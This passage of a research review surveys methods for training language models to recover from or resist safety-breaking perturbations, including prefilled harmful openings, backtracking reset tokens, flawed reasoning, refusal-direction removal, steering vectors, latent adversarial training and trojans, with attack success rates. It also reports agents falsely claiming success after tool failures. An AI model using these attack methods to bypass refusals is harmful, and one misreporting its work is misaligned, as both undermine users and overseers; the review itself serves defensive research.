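Damage from fine-tuning is the most convincing explanation for the results on harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera and Africa cite earlier findings that even light fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse them. Their own training also damaged other abilities. Gemma's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Gemma also had the largest increase in susceptibility. They link that increase to Gemma's strong detection, but the two Qwen models don't fit. The larger one detected more injections than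 Gemma, but its susceptibility rose about half as much. The smaller one detected nearly as many and had the smallest increase.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa also reduced the damage by scaling down the LoRA add-on after training. With the add-on at 70% of its full strength, Gemma still detected 77% of injections and its GSM8K score recovered to 66.5%. The same scaling could test whether the damage or detection itself makes the model easier to steer. If susceptibility to steering also returned towards its original level while detection stayed high, the damage would be the cause. A cleaner control would be a model fine-tuned for as long on the same prompts without injections.

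Fonseca Rivera and Africa's other explanation is that detection and answering use separate pathways. As the injected vector passes through Gemma's later layers, the change it causes turns towards one shared direction, whatever the concept was. The cosine similarity to that direction rises from about 0.2 at the injection to 0.75 at the last layer, where the model reads it out as a report. When they added the predicted end result directly at the last layer, the probability of a report was the same as after a real injection. By the time the change reaches that layer, earlier layers have already used the perturbed state to work out the answer. Writing the report down could still help, because later tokens would have it as context, but a model answering a factual question has no reason to write one.

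The training examples suggest a further reason. Every example with a concept vector rewarded the model for naming the injected concept, and none showed it answering an ordinary question normally despite the vector. The model practised turning an injected vector into words, which is close to what an attacker wants. Training a model to report injections without naming the concept would test this. If that model were less susceptible than the published ones, naming the concept would be part of the problem.

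Detection and resistance could still be compatible. A model that could estimate αv well enough to name the concept would have much of the information it needs to subtract the vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the model would learn to do this only if it were explicitly trained to produce correct outputs despite the perturbation. They leave open whether such a model would still report the perturbations it had resisted.

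## Training on recovery from bad text

Most recovery training uses text, because anyone can write a bad passage and its correction without access to a model's activations. Each training example starts with a harmful opening, a flawed argument or a failed step, and the model learns to switch to the response it should have given from the start.

### A bad opening is also an internal disturbance

Prefilling a model's answer with an opening such as "Sure, here is" changes the model's activations as well as the text, and the key-value cache carries that change to later tokens. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that a model that complies after such an opening still represents the request as harmful, and that restoring the internal state it has when refusing brings back most refusals.

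A model's internal state after a bad opening is more natural than a steered one. The model's ordinary computation produced all of it, so the activations match the text, which isn't guaranteed after steering. A bad opening also resembles a perturbation applied only once, since nothing renews it while the model writes its correction. Recovering from bad text should therefore be easier than recovering from steering.

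### Refusals a few tokens deep

Ordinary refusal training does little to prepare a model to recover from a harmful start to its answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) took harmful answers to 330 requests and compared the predictions of chat models with those of their base models at each token. They used the KL divergence, which is 0 when two models give every token the same probability and grows as their predictions differ more. In both Llama 2 and Gemma, the chat and base versions differed strongly over the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much less after that. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

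A shallow refusal can look complete in ordinary tests. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.001 and, once started, continues it with probability 0.9. Without a prefill, it gives a harmful answer less than once in a thousand attempts, but with one it does so 90% of the time. Qi and colleagues measured a less extreme effect in Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the attack success rate was 42% when they prefilled five tokens of a harmful answer and 57% when they prefilled 40. The first words of an answer can also prevent harm. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot".

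Like the car that never learned to steer back from the edge of the road, the model gets almost no practice at recovering from a harmful opening. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, which hardly ever begin harmfully once the model has learned to open with a refusal.

Qi and colleagues filled the gap with safety recovery examples. Each one combines a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model sees the first k tokens of h and trains on r as the continuation:

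loss = 0.2 × [−log p(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + 0.8 × [−log p(y′ | x′)]

Both terms are averages over examples. In half the cases k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it is a random number from 1 to 100. The refusal can begin mid-sentence, which makes the text incoherent. People and models wouldn't write such examples unprompted, so they have to be constructed. The second term uses harmless requests x′ with the original model's own answers y′, so that the model doesn't change its behaviour elsewhere.

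Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on just 256 such examples cut the success rate of prefill attacks to 2.8% with five prefilled tokens and 4.5% with 40. In a comparison of general helpfulness against an older model, its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training also weakened other attacks, though they still succeeded more often than prefills. Adding a computer-optimised string to the request worked on 18.4% of requests, down from 36.5%, and varying the sampling settings worked on 11.3%, down from 54.9%. Fine-tuning the model on harmful data could still remove the refusals.

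The prefill test closely resembles the training, since its openings of up to 40 tokens are well within the trained range of up to 100. The main comparison is also with the original model rather than a model trained on the same number of ordinary refusals, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the harmful openings.

### Taking the bad text back

If a model refuses after writing 100 harmful tokens, those tokens remain in the answer. To remove such text, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to emit a special reset token, after which the software discards everything written so far and keeps only the new answer. In imitation learning terms, this can make even a serious lapse recoverable, provided the software withholds the text until a reset is no longer possible. It doesn't protect against someone who runs the model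 on their own computer, because they can read the discarded text.

The first training stage resembles the method of Qi and colleagues, with the reset token added before the safe answer. A safety classifier selects openings that are already recognisably unsafe, and the loss again excludes the opening. The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In some pairs, the better answer starts unsafely, resets and continues safely, while the worse one stays unsafe throughout. In the others, the better answer is safe throughout, while the worse one starts safely, resets and turns unsafe.

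Zhang and colleagues trained base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and tested them on 1,033 harmful requests. After both training stages, Llama gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of requests, compared with 5.2% after the same training without resets. For Gemma, the rates were 6.1% and 10.8%. The first stage alone did little because Llama then reset in only 0.2% of its answers, compared with 49.9% after DPO. Qi and colleagues got large gains from fine-tuning alone, perhaps because their chat model could already refuse harmful requests, whereas these base models had to learn when to use a new token.

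A model that would otherwise give unsafe answers 5% of the time should not need to reset half of its answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some resets clearly follow safe openings. The second kind of preference pair may be partly responsible. Its worse answer contains a needless reset but also ends unsafely, so the model can learn to avoid the unsafe ending without learning to avoid the reset. Needless resets delay responses to harmful requests by about a second. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of the delay with little loss of safety, and the models almost never reset on ordinary requests.

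Random sampling at a temperature of 1 raised the comparison Llama's rate of unsafe answers from 5.2% to 14.4%, but raised the backtracking model's only from 1.5% to 2.8%. But when Zhang and colleagues drew ten answers to each request, the backtracking model still gave at least one unsafe answer to 16% of the requests.

Prefilled openings succeeded on 85.0% of requests with the comparison model and 2.6% with the backtracking model. An optimised string meant to produce the same sort of opening succeeded on 16.5% with the backtracking model, even though the model had to write the opening instead of having it inserted. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the gibberish string puts the model into an unfamiliar state. Long prompts in the style of handwritten jailbreaks succeeded on 37.0%. The training therefore helped less when the prompt was strange as well as the opening.

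Later versions discard less text. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that a full reset is wasteful when one sentence in several pages is toxic, and lets the model go back to any point and replace only the bad passage. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model names the type of violation and states how many tokens to remove.

### Flawed starting thoughts

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives them a chance to notice mistakes. But they too tend to continue a chain of thought that starts badly. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several models the first 200 words of reasoning from a small, unsafe model. The share of safe answers fell from 72% to 35% for a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek, and from 95% to 77% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

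Their method, RECAP, uses such openings in training. It pairs harmful requests with reasoning from a poorly aligned model that leads towards compliance, and harmless requests with reasoning from an overcautious model that leads towards refusal. The model continues the reasoning, writes an answer and receives a reward based only on the answer. Following the opening earns a low reward in both cases, so the model can't succeed by always refusing or always complying.

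No one writes the correction for the model. For each prompt it generates a group of attempts, and the training strengthens each attempt in proportion to

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one of four attempts recovers and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempt gets A = 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The procedure counts only the tokens after the injected opening. It drops any prompt on which all attempts fail, because there is no successful attempt to compare them with. The model therefore has to recover sometimes by chance before training can make recovery more frequent.

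Peng and colleagues trained on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that look dangerous and 3,000 mathematics problems. The mathematics problems never had flawed openings. The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek. The last column is a helpfulness score on harmless requests that look dangerous, and the other figures are percentages of safe answers.

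| Training on the same prompts | Harmful requests | Same requests after unsafe thoughts | Jailbreak prompts | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 45.1 | 24.4 | 90.4 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 73.5 | 57.5 | 71.6 | 80.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96.8 | 79.2 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 88.8 | 91.9 |

This comparison is better controlled than the earlier ones because ordinary reinforcement learning used the same prompts without the flawed openings. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone accounted for 34 of the 54 points gained on unsafe thoughts, and the flawed openings added the other 20. They also added 16 points on jailbreak prompts, where nobody had tampered with the model's reasoning. Mathematics scores did not fall.

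The openings have to be flawed for this training to work. When Peng and colleagues used safe reasoning as the opening, the model did worse than with no opening, presumably because it could get the reward by continuing the reasoning it was given. The model also has to be trained to start well on its own. Safety was highest when about half of the prompts had flawed openings, and it fell when all the harmful prompts had them.

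Two further tests show how stable the behaviour is. Restarting the model's reasoning with the same bad opening up to three times lowered the share of safe answers only to 97.4%, compared with 69.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning. In the second test, the injected text replaced the whole chain of thought and the model had to answer immediately, yet the Llama model was still safe 98.1% of the time. Peng and colleagues attribute much of RECAP's success to more frequent self-reflection, but the model could not reflect before answering in the second test. It must also have learned to give the injected reasoning less weight, which is closer to resisting bad text than to recovering from it.

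### Letting a teacher score the student's own text

In all three methods, the bad text used for training comes from a dataset or another model. DAgger instead collects corrections in the states that the learner itself reaches. Its counterpart for language models is on-policy distillation, in which a student writes an answer and a teacher model scores every token of it. The usual loss, averaged over the student's own text, is

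log p_student(token) − log p_teacher(token)

This average is the reverse KL divergence. If the student wrote a token to which it assigned a probability of 50% and the teacher assigns it 1%, the penalty is log 50, or about 3.9. If both assign it 50%, the penalty is zero. Ordinary distillation uses text the teacher wrote, so it rarely trains the student on what to do after a mistake only the student would make.

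Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* credits DAgger as an inspiration. In 150 training steps, the method raised a Qwen3-8B base model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 60% to 70%. The laboratory estimates that reaching 70% by training on more teacher-written text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation. The teacher was the finished Qwen3-8B, which is the same size as the student. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), students outperformed a teacher of their own size on school mathematics. Both results matter for recovery training because the natural teacher there is an undisturbed copy of the same model.

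However, the teacher's predictions are conditioned on the student's text, so mistakes in that text can skew them as well as the student's own. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalises the words where the student goes wrong but not the incorrect final answer, because that answer follows from the text before it.

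Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, studied this problem in agents that do simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. They let the teacher take over at the points where it and the student disagreed most. From there, the teacher finished the household tasks 44% of the time and the student 40%. In the science tasks, the teacher finished 28% of the time and the student 19%. The gains are modest, but they show that the teacher could often recover. Its token scores didn't reflect this ability. Looking around once more is always a reasonable next step, so the teacher barely penalised it, and the student learned to delay until it ran out of turns.

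Zhao and Yu addressed this by showing the teacher one of its own successful takeovers while it scored the student's text, then training a copy to give the same scores without seeing the takeover. A 4-billion-parameter student trained with this copy as its teacher finished 82% of household tasks, compared with 66% with ordinary on-policy distillation. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) makes a related objection to using DAgger directly with agents: many actions can be judged right or wrong only later, and the teacher makes mistakes too.

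A teacher with shallow refusals would presumably give poor guidance after a harmful opening. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that when the teacher is the same model with added safety guidelines, its guidance collapses late in an answer that began badly. Giving the teacher only the request, or first training it to recover, could avoid this problem.

On-policy training nevertheless has advantages for safety. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) found that on-policy training transferred a safer model's behaviour to a student better than training on the safer model's answers did. Training on those answers could leave the student less robust than ordinary safety training. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that on-policy training also balanced safety and reasoning ability better, especially in small models. But the push towards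 safety can also affect unrelated behaviour, and *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) describes models that became less expressive as a result.

### Repairing failed tool calls

An agent can also go off course because a tool fails. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) took records of agents using software tools, cut each record off at an injected error such as a timeout, and had GPT-5 write a repair. They trained four models with LoRA on more than 50,000 of these records, with an extra loss term for the repair tokens. During use, the system also looked up the most similar of about 55 known failures and applied the fix recommended for it.

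Gemma-3-12B recovered from 24% of failures without this training, 33% after training on successful records only, and 90% with the full system. Much of the gain came from the lookup, so these figures overstate how much training on recovery data improves on behaviour cloning. Without the lookup, Gemma's recovery rate was 61%. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 80% to 49%, the same as after training on successful records alone, so it is unclear whether that model learned anything about recovery from the repairs. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, which may have favoured a system trained on GPT-5's repairs.

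Tool failures are easier to notice than most disturbances because they produce an error message. The experiment also tested competence rather than values. Its closest measure of values was how often an agent claimed success after a failure. Untrained Gemma did so after 71% of failures, and the full system reduced this to 17%. This improvement in accurate reporting is useful, but it doesn't show whether the agent would refuse a harmful task. An agent that has learned to work around failed calls might even work around a deliberate block.

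### From text to perturbed activations

The attacks in the refusal experiments used text, sampling or fine-tuning, and none added a vector to the activations. McKenzie and colleagues did test text-trained models under steering. They found that training on written self-corrections made the models try to correct themselves more often but did not raise the share of attempts that succeeded. For refusals, the best evidence comes from two studies of how refusal training shapes a model's internals, neither of which used recovery examples.

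Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to refuse in three ways: by imitating answers, by imitating answers with written reasoning, and by learning from preferred and rejected answers. On one benchmark, text attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time against the reasoning-trained Gemma and 31.0% of the time against the Gemma trained on plain answers. But when both were steered at the same nominal strength, the reasoning-trained model's behaviour changed more. Steering towards refusal lowered attack success on another benchmark by 18.8 points in that model and 8 points in the other.

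This suggests that robustness to text and robustness to steering don't always occur together, although each model had its own steering vector and the push was in the safe direction. In the preference-trained Gemma, a push away from refusal reduced over-refusal from 31% to 20% and barely increased attack success. That is encouraging, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report the same push for the other two Gemmas, so we can't tell whether the training method caused the result.

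Coherence depended more on the model than on the training. Strong steering barely changed Gemma's accuracy on a multiple-choice test, whichever of the three kinds of training it had received. Llama's accuracy fell to between 0 and 4%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers. But Llama scored only 29 to 36% without steering, so the test is a crude measure of what it lost.

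Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers a reason why refusals may be fragile inside the model. Safety datasets often begin refusals with the same few words. Each example then pushes the activations in nearly the same direction during training, and refusal comes to depend on that direction. To quantify this, Labunets uses the stable rank, which roughly counts the directions that carry substantial weight. For the first words of the refusals alone, it is

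stable rank = 1 / (share of the most common first word)

The stable rank is 1 if every refusal starts with "I", 2 if half do, and 16 if 16 first words are equally common. The corresponding figure for the activations also rises, but much less.

Labunets fine-tuned copies of a one-billion-parameter model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with refusals that began with between 1 and 16 different first words. The models refused equally often before Labunets removed the main refusal direction from their activations. Afterwards, those trained on more varied openings refused more often. The test was small and didn't include dangerous requests, and an attacker could try to remove several directions. Labunets doesn't consider varied wording a complete defence.

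If the result holds for larger models, recovery examples that always return to "I cannot fulfill your request" may teach recovery at many positions in the text but still rely on one direction in the activations. A reset token is the extreme case because every recovery starts with the same token. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an attacker can't change that token's probability, but someone with access to the activations might be able to. Designers of defences against activation attacks don't seem to rely on transfer. *INSEP* (2026), for example, protects against removal of the refusal direction and trains on prefilled openings as a separate term.

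Transfer probably depends on whether a harmful opening and a steering vector disturb the model similarly. One could check this by averaging the change in activations that harmful openings cause and comparing its direction with a vector that steers towards compliance. If the directions are close, a model trained on safety recovery examples should resist the vector better than one trained on the same refusals without the harmful openings. If they are nearly perpendicular, text-level training will probably need to be combined with training on the activations themselves.

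## Training on perturbed hidden states

Training a model on bad text protects it against steering only if what it learns transfers from text to activations. Several groups have avoided relying on this transfer by perturbing the activations during training, with the model's normal answer or a refusal as the target. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on recovery training, although most concern refusals. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the perturbation. Some add random noise, some remove a direction known to control refusal, and others search for the perturbation that does the most damage.

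### Random noise

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, first measured how easily random noise breaks refusals. While a model answered a harmful request, they added a random vector δ to the activation h at one layer. Before adding it, they rescaled the vector so that its entries had the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as the entries of h:

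δ′ = μ(h) + σ(h) · (δ − μ(δ)) / σ(δ)

The rescaling makes the perturbation δ′ exactly as long as h, because a vector's squared length is its number of entries times (μ² + σ²). These perturbations are therefore not small, although Gu and colleagues describe them that way.

At the most vulnerable layer, the noise made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with 41% of 100 harmful requests and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 45%. A perturbation computed from the gradient of a harmful answer raised these figures to 82% and 74%. Gu and colleagues also report that noise in at least one layer succeeded on 96% of requests to Llama. Each request had 32 chances to succeed, one per layer, which makes this figure less alarming. If each chance succeeded independently 10% of the time, at least one would succeed for 97% of requests. The judge model agreed with human labels on only 79% of a sample of answers, so some of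 the successes may be the judge's mistakes.

The random noise has such a large norm that it probably disrupts refusals by degrading the whole hidden state, as it would disrupt anything else the model was doing. Its success therefore need not contradict the argument that a random vector barely affects any given concept.

Gu and colleagues then used the same noise for training, in a method they call Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training (LAPT). They collected 4,862 cases from eight models in which noise at a particular layer had turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. They trained on 60% of the cases, adding noise at the vulnerable layer and using the model's original safe answer as the target. Training took only 20 steps. To limit the damage to other abilities, they then averaged the new weights with the old ones:

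θ = λ θ_trained + (1 − λ) θ_original

They chose the largest λ, up to 0.5, that kept accuracy on a common-sense test within five percentage points of the original.

On the held-out cases, the attack success rate at the most vulnerable layer fell from 36% to 13% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 60% to 28% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, both with a λ of 0.5. It fell only from 35% to 30% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where λ was 0.1, so the final model kept a tenth of the change. Scores on GSM8K's mathematics problems fell by one to four points in these three models.

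It is hard to tell how much the noise contributed to these gains because Gu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same safe answers without noise. After training, Qwen's compliance with another set of harmful requests fell from 63% to 16% even when it was not perturbed, which extra practice at refusing could explain. Gu and colleagues also told the judge to count irrelevant or nonsensical answers as safe. A model that responded to noise with gibberish would therefore score as robust, so the results provide little evidence about coherence.

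Noise can also improve a model for reasons unrelated to robustness. In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) added noise to the embedding vectors while fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B to follow instructions. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality, rose from 29.8% to 64.7%. This gain was on ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show that the model would tolerate a perturbation while answering.

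Engineers who run models on analogue chips have a practical reason to train for coherence under noise. These chips store weights as physical properties of memory devices, which never hold exactly the intended values, so the activations are slightly wrong too. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) describes training a LoRA add-on with simulated hardware noise. The add-on learns to cope with the noise's statistical profile, without information about the exact error in each weight. Sample outputs from language models remained coherent under these constraints, though these are examples, not measurements. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) continues this work, also without retraining the full model. Unlike steering, hardware noise is not chosen to push the model towards a particular answer.

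### Removing the refusal direction

Random noise lies almost entirely in directions that have little to do with refusal. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) instead removed one direction that matters for refusal, computed as the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. They called their method ReFAT.

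Yu and colleagues chose the refusal direction after studying four kinds of text-based jailbreak, including optimised strings and handwritten templates. All four shifted the activations of harmful requests against this direction. When the researchers restored the component along it to its usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. Removing the direction during training might therefore simulate many different text attacks.

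Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the refusal direction is close to the worst possible perturbation. They compared it with 99 random vectors of the same length, most of which did less damage. This is weak evidence, because a random vector usually has little effect on any particular behaviour.

Yu and colleagues trained the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. For some of these requests, they removed the refusal direction from the request's activations at every layer, so the model had to recognise the danger by other means. They did not perturb the activations for harmless requests. Because the refusal direction shifts as the weights change, they recomputed it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. This takes little compute because it needs no gradient search.

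They then tested whether the trained models still refused when the direction was removed. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The middle column is for models trained on the same data with the direction left in place.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

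Exposure to the perturbation accounts for almost all of the improvement in Llama, whereas ordinary refusal training accounts for about two thirds of it in Gemma. ReFAT also helped against attacks made through text. When another language model repeatedly rewrote the harmful requests, the attack succeeded on 11.5% of them in Llama after ReFAT, compared with 29.1% after ordinary refusal training. Without any attack, the ReFAT model gave harmful answers slightly more often, to 7.6% of requests compared with 4.9% for the model given ordinary refusal training.

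In the paper's sample answers, the ReFAT model appears to recover. With the refusal direction removed, the original Llama answered a request about identity theft with "A sneaky question!" and began to list the steps. The ReFAT model opened in the same joking tone, then refused in fluent English. Its training loss had counted every token from the start of the refusal, which rewards resisting the perturbation, yet the model still recovered after a disturbed opening. Yu and colleagues show only two such answers, so it is unclear how common this is.

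ReFAT often failed when a jailbreak got the model to use Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suggest that the instructions they used to compute the refusal direction weren't varied enough. That would mean the model had learned to refuse without one version of that direction but still depended on others.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, removed the direction from only some layers and tokens, chosen at random. In their method, DeepRefusal, the state at each layer and token becomes

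h′ = h − Q · M · (r̂·h) r̂

where r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. Q is drawn once for each layer and M once for each token in it, and each is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. If p were 0.5, a quarter of all states would lose their component along r̂.

Leaving some layers intact means the model can still rebuild its refusal. Suppose the state has a component of 4 along r̂ after layer 10, and the perturbation removes it. If layer 12 detects other signs of danger and adds 3 along r̂, the model may still refuse. Training reinforces this recovery in later layers. Xie and colleagues computed r̂ once, before training, because updating it during training was unstable in their experiments.

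DeepRefusal also inserts 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer before some of the target refusals, as Qi and colleagues did. The model then has to move from harmful text to a refusal while its activations are still perturbed. McKenzie and colleagues trained on written self-corrections without steering, so their method lacked this combination. DeepRefusal fits the definition of recovery training more closely than any of the methods above. Xie and colleagues report that it cut attack success rates by about 95% across four model families and six kinds of attack, including harmful prefills and removal of the refusal direction. However, all of its recoveries end in a refusal, so they don't show whether the model could return to an ordinary question.

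### Searching for the worst perturbation

Latent adversarial training doesn't require anyone to know in advance which direction matters. In the version that Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) describe in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, the objective is

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(h + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the correct answer, L for the loss on that answer, and ε for the greatest length the perturbation may have. The inner maximum is a search and the outer minimum is an update of the weights. Training alternates between them:

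1. The model processes a training example up to the chosen layer, which gives h.
2. The search computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, which is the direction that makes the correct answer less likely fastest.
3. It moves δ a small step in that direction. If δ is now longer than ε, it shortens δ to length ε. It repeats steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. With δ fixed, an ordinary training step changes the weights to make the correct answer more likely at h + δ.
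5. The next example starts with a new search, because the update may have changed which perturbation is worst.

For a short perturbation, the worst δ points along g, the gradient of the loss at h, and raises the loss by about ε‖g‖. With ε = 1 and ‖g‖ = 5, the increase is about 5. A random vector of the same length in 4,096 dimensions would typically change the loss by only about 0.08. Latent adversarial training therefore penalises the size of the gradient, while training with random noise penalises only curvature.

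Casper and colleagues directly compared searched perturbations with random noise of the same length. They also tried perturbing the input or the embeddings instead of a deeper layer. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on a mixture of good and bad answers and planted eight trojans, trigger words that make the model produce a fixed nonsense string. They then fine-tuned it further on good answers only, while perturbing layer 4 of 32, and measured how much it had forgotten the bad answers and the trojans. Across their experiments with images and text, searched perturbations at the best layer usually gave a better balance between ordinary performance and robustness than random noise.

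The trojan results were less reliable. LAT removed trojans better than embedding perturbations did on one dataset and worse on another. In some runs, every kind of perturbation training, including random noise, entrenched a trojan. Casper and colleagues also found that LAT was sensitive to the choice of layer and needed more tuning than the other methods.

They used perturbations as a substitute for unknown failures that ordinary inputs might trigger, not to make the model resist activation attacks. They therefore tested the model on inputs rather than steered activations. During training, they clipped the perturbed activations to the range seen in the current batch to keep them relevant.

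Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the search a specific harmful answer ỹ to aim for. It looks for the δ that minimises

−log p(ỹ | x, h + δ)

and the weight update then teaches the model to refuse under that δ. This is called targeted LAT. In their jailbreaking experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate length limit for each. They perturbed only the prompt's tokens, because the search and the weight update use different answers. An earlier, untargeted version did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

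In Llama-3-8B, harmful prefills succeeded on 48.8% of requests before training, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training and 6.8% after refusal training with LAT. When an attacking language model rewrote the requests, ordinary refusal training raised the success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, but adding LAT lowered it to 3.3%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their automatic judge sometimes overstated the attacks' success. The LAT model was also trained with perturbed embeddings, so perturbing the deeper layers may not explain all of the improvement.

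Every attack in this comparison used text. Yu and colleagues tested the released LAT model against a simple perturbation of its activations and found that LAT gave little protection. With the refusal direction removed, the model gave harmful answers to 45.0% of requests, compared with 53.3% for the original Llama. One possible reason is that LAT had trained the model against the worst limited perturbations that a search could find at four layers, while the test removed the direction at every layer.

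### Covering more prompts

Adversarial training searches for the worst perturbation for each prompt in the training data, but it doesn't cover prompts missing from that data. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is why rephrasing a request in the past tense can still defeat adversarially trained models.

They generated more prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. They gave it a harmful answer and had it write requests that could have led to that answer. For each type of harmful behaviour it wrote 1,000 prompts, and they kept the 16 that worked best on the model they wanted to protect. During training, they searched for a harmful perturbation of each prompt's token embeddings and did not perturb deeper layers.

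Hu and colleagues also trained models using each half of the method separately. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of two attacks against Llama-3-8B.

| Training | Prompts written by the diffusion model | Many random variations of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 99 |
| Perturbed embeddings only | 88 | 0 |
| Varied prompts only | 23 | 88 |
| Both | 32 | 0 |

Training on perturbed embeddings eliminated one vulnerability and barely affected the other. Training on varied prompts had nearly the opposite effect, so perturbing internal vectors evidently isn't a substitute for varied training data.

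Hu and colleagues' headline result is less persuasive. They count a harmful behaviour as broken if any of their five attacks elicits it, and report that 36% of behaviours were broken with their method and 94% with LAT. But LAT's figure comes entirely from one attack, which uses prompts written by the diffusion model. The other four each succeeded against LAT at most 15% of the time. The diffusion attack generates prompts the same way Hu and colleagues generated their training data, so it favours their method.

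### Covering more perturbations

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, search for many perturbations at once, without specifying what the model should output under them. They do this because targeted LAT aims for a fixed harmful answer, so its perturbations tend to produce similar kinds of compliance, while real jailbreaks may lead a model into role play, code or another language.

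They start with 64 random directions, v₁ to v₆₄. They add each one to every token at layer 10, measure how it moves the state at layer 20, and average that movement over eight harmful requests. Inconsistent movements cancel in the average, so a direction produces a large average only if it affects different requests in a similar way. The 64 average movements form the columns of a matrix C, and the search adjusts the directions to maximise C's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values.

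The nuclear norm is larger when the movements are large and point in different directions. For two perpendicular movements of length 3, it is 3 + 3 = 6, but if they point the same way, it is only √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2. The search therefore scores higher by finding a second way to disturb the model than by finding the same way twice.

The search finds perturbations that cause harmful outputs, even though harm is not part of this objective. In one run, the share of harmful outputs rose from 17% with the random starting directions to a peak of 72%, then fell to 67% after nine steps. Some directions made the model answer in code, and others made it role-play or reply in another language. The model was then trained to refuse harmful requests under all of these directions.

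Chen and colleagues also ran the experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of exposure. They trained four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same data and varied only the perturbations: none, a single direction aimed at a fixed harmful answer, all 512 directions from a larger search, or the 64 most dissimilar of those 512. They then measured how harmful each copy's answers to jailbreak prompts were and how unlikely a refusal became under all 512 directions.

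The copy trained without perturbations learned the training refusals fastest and ended with the lowest training loss, but it did worst on both measures, so more practice at refusing was not enough. The copy with one targeted direction did somewhat better. The copies with 64 and 512 directions did about equally well, and much better than the other two.

This is good evidence that training with perturbations improves robustness more than training on the same data without them, which agrees with the ReFAT comparison in Llama. The jailbreak scores matter most, because the other measure uses directions also used to train two of the copies.

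Chen and colleagues conclude that the variety of directions helps, rather than their number. The experiment supports only part of this. Training on 448 more directions added little once the model had trained on 64 dissimilar ones, but no copy trained on 64 similar directions, so we don't know whether those would have failed. The search also used a different method to find the direction for the single-direction copy. Training further copies on 64 similar directions and on 64 random ones would settle the question.

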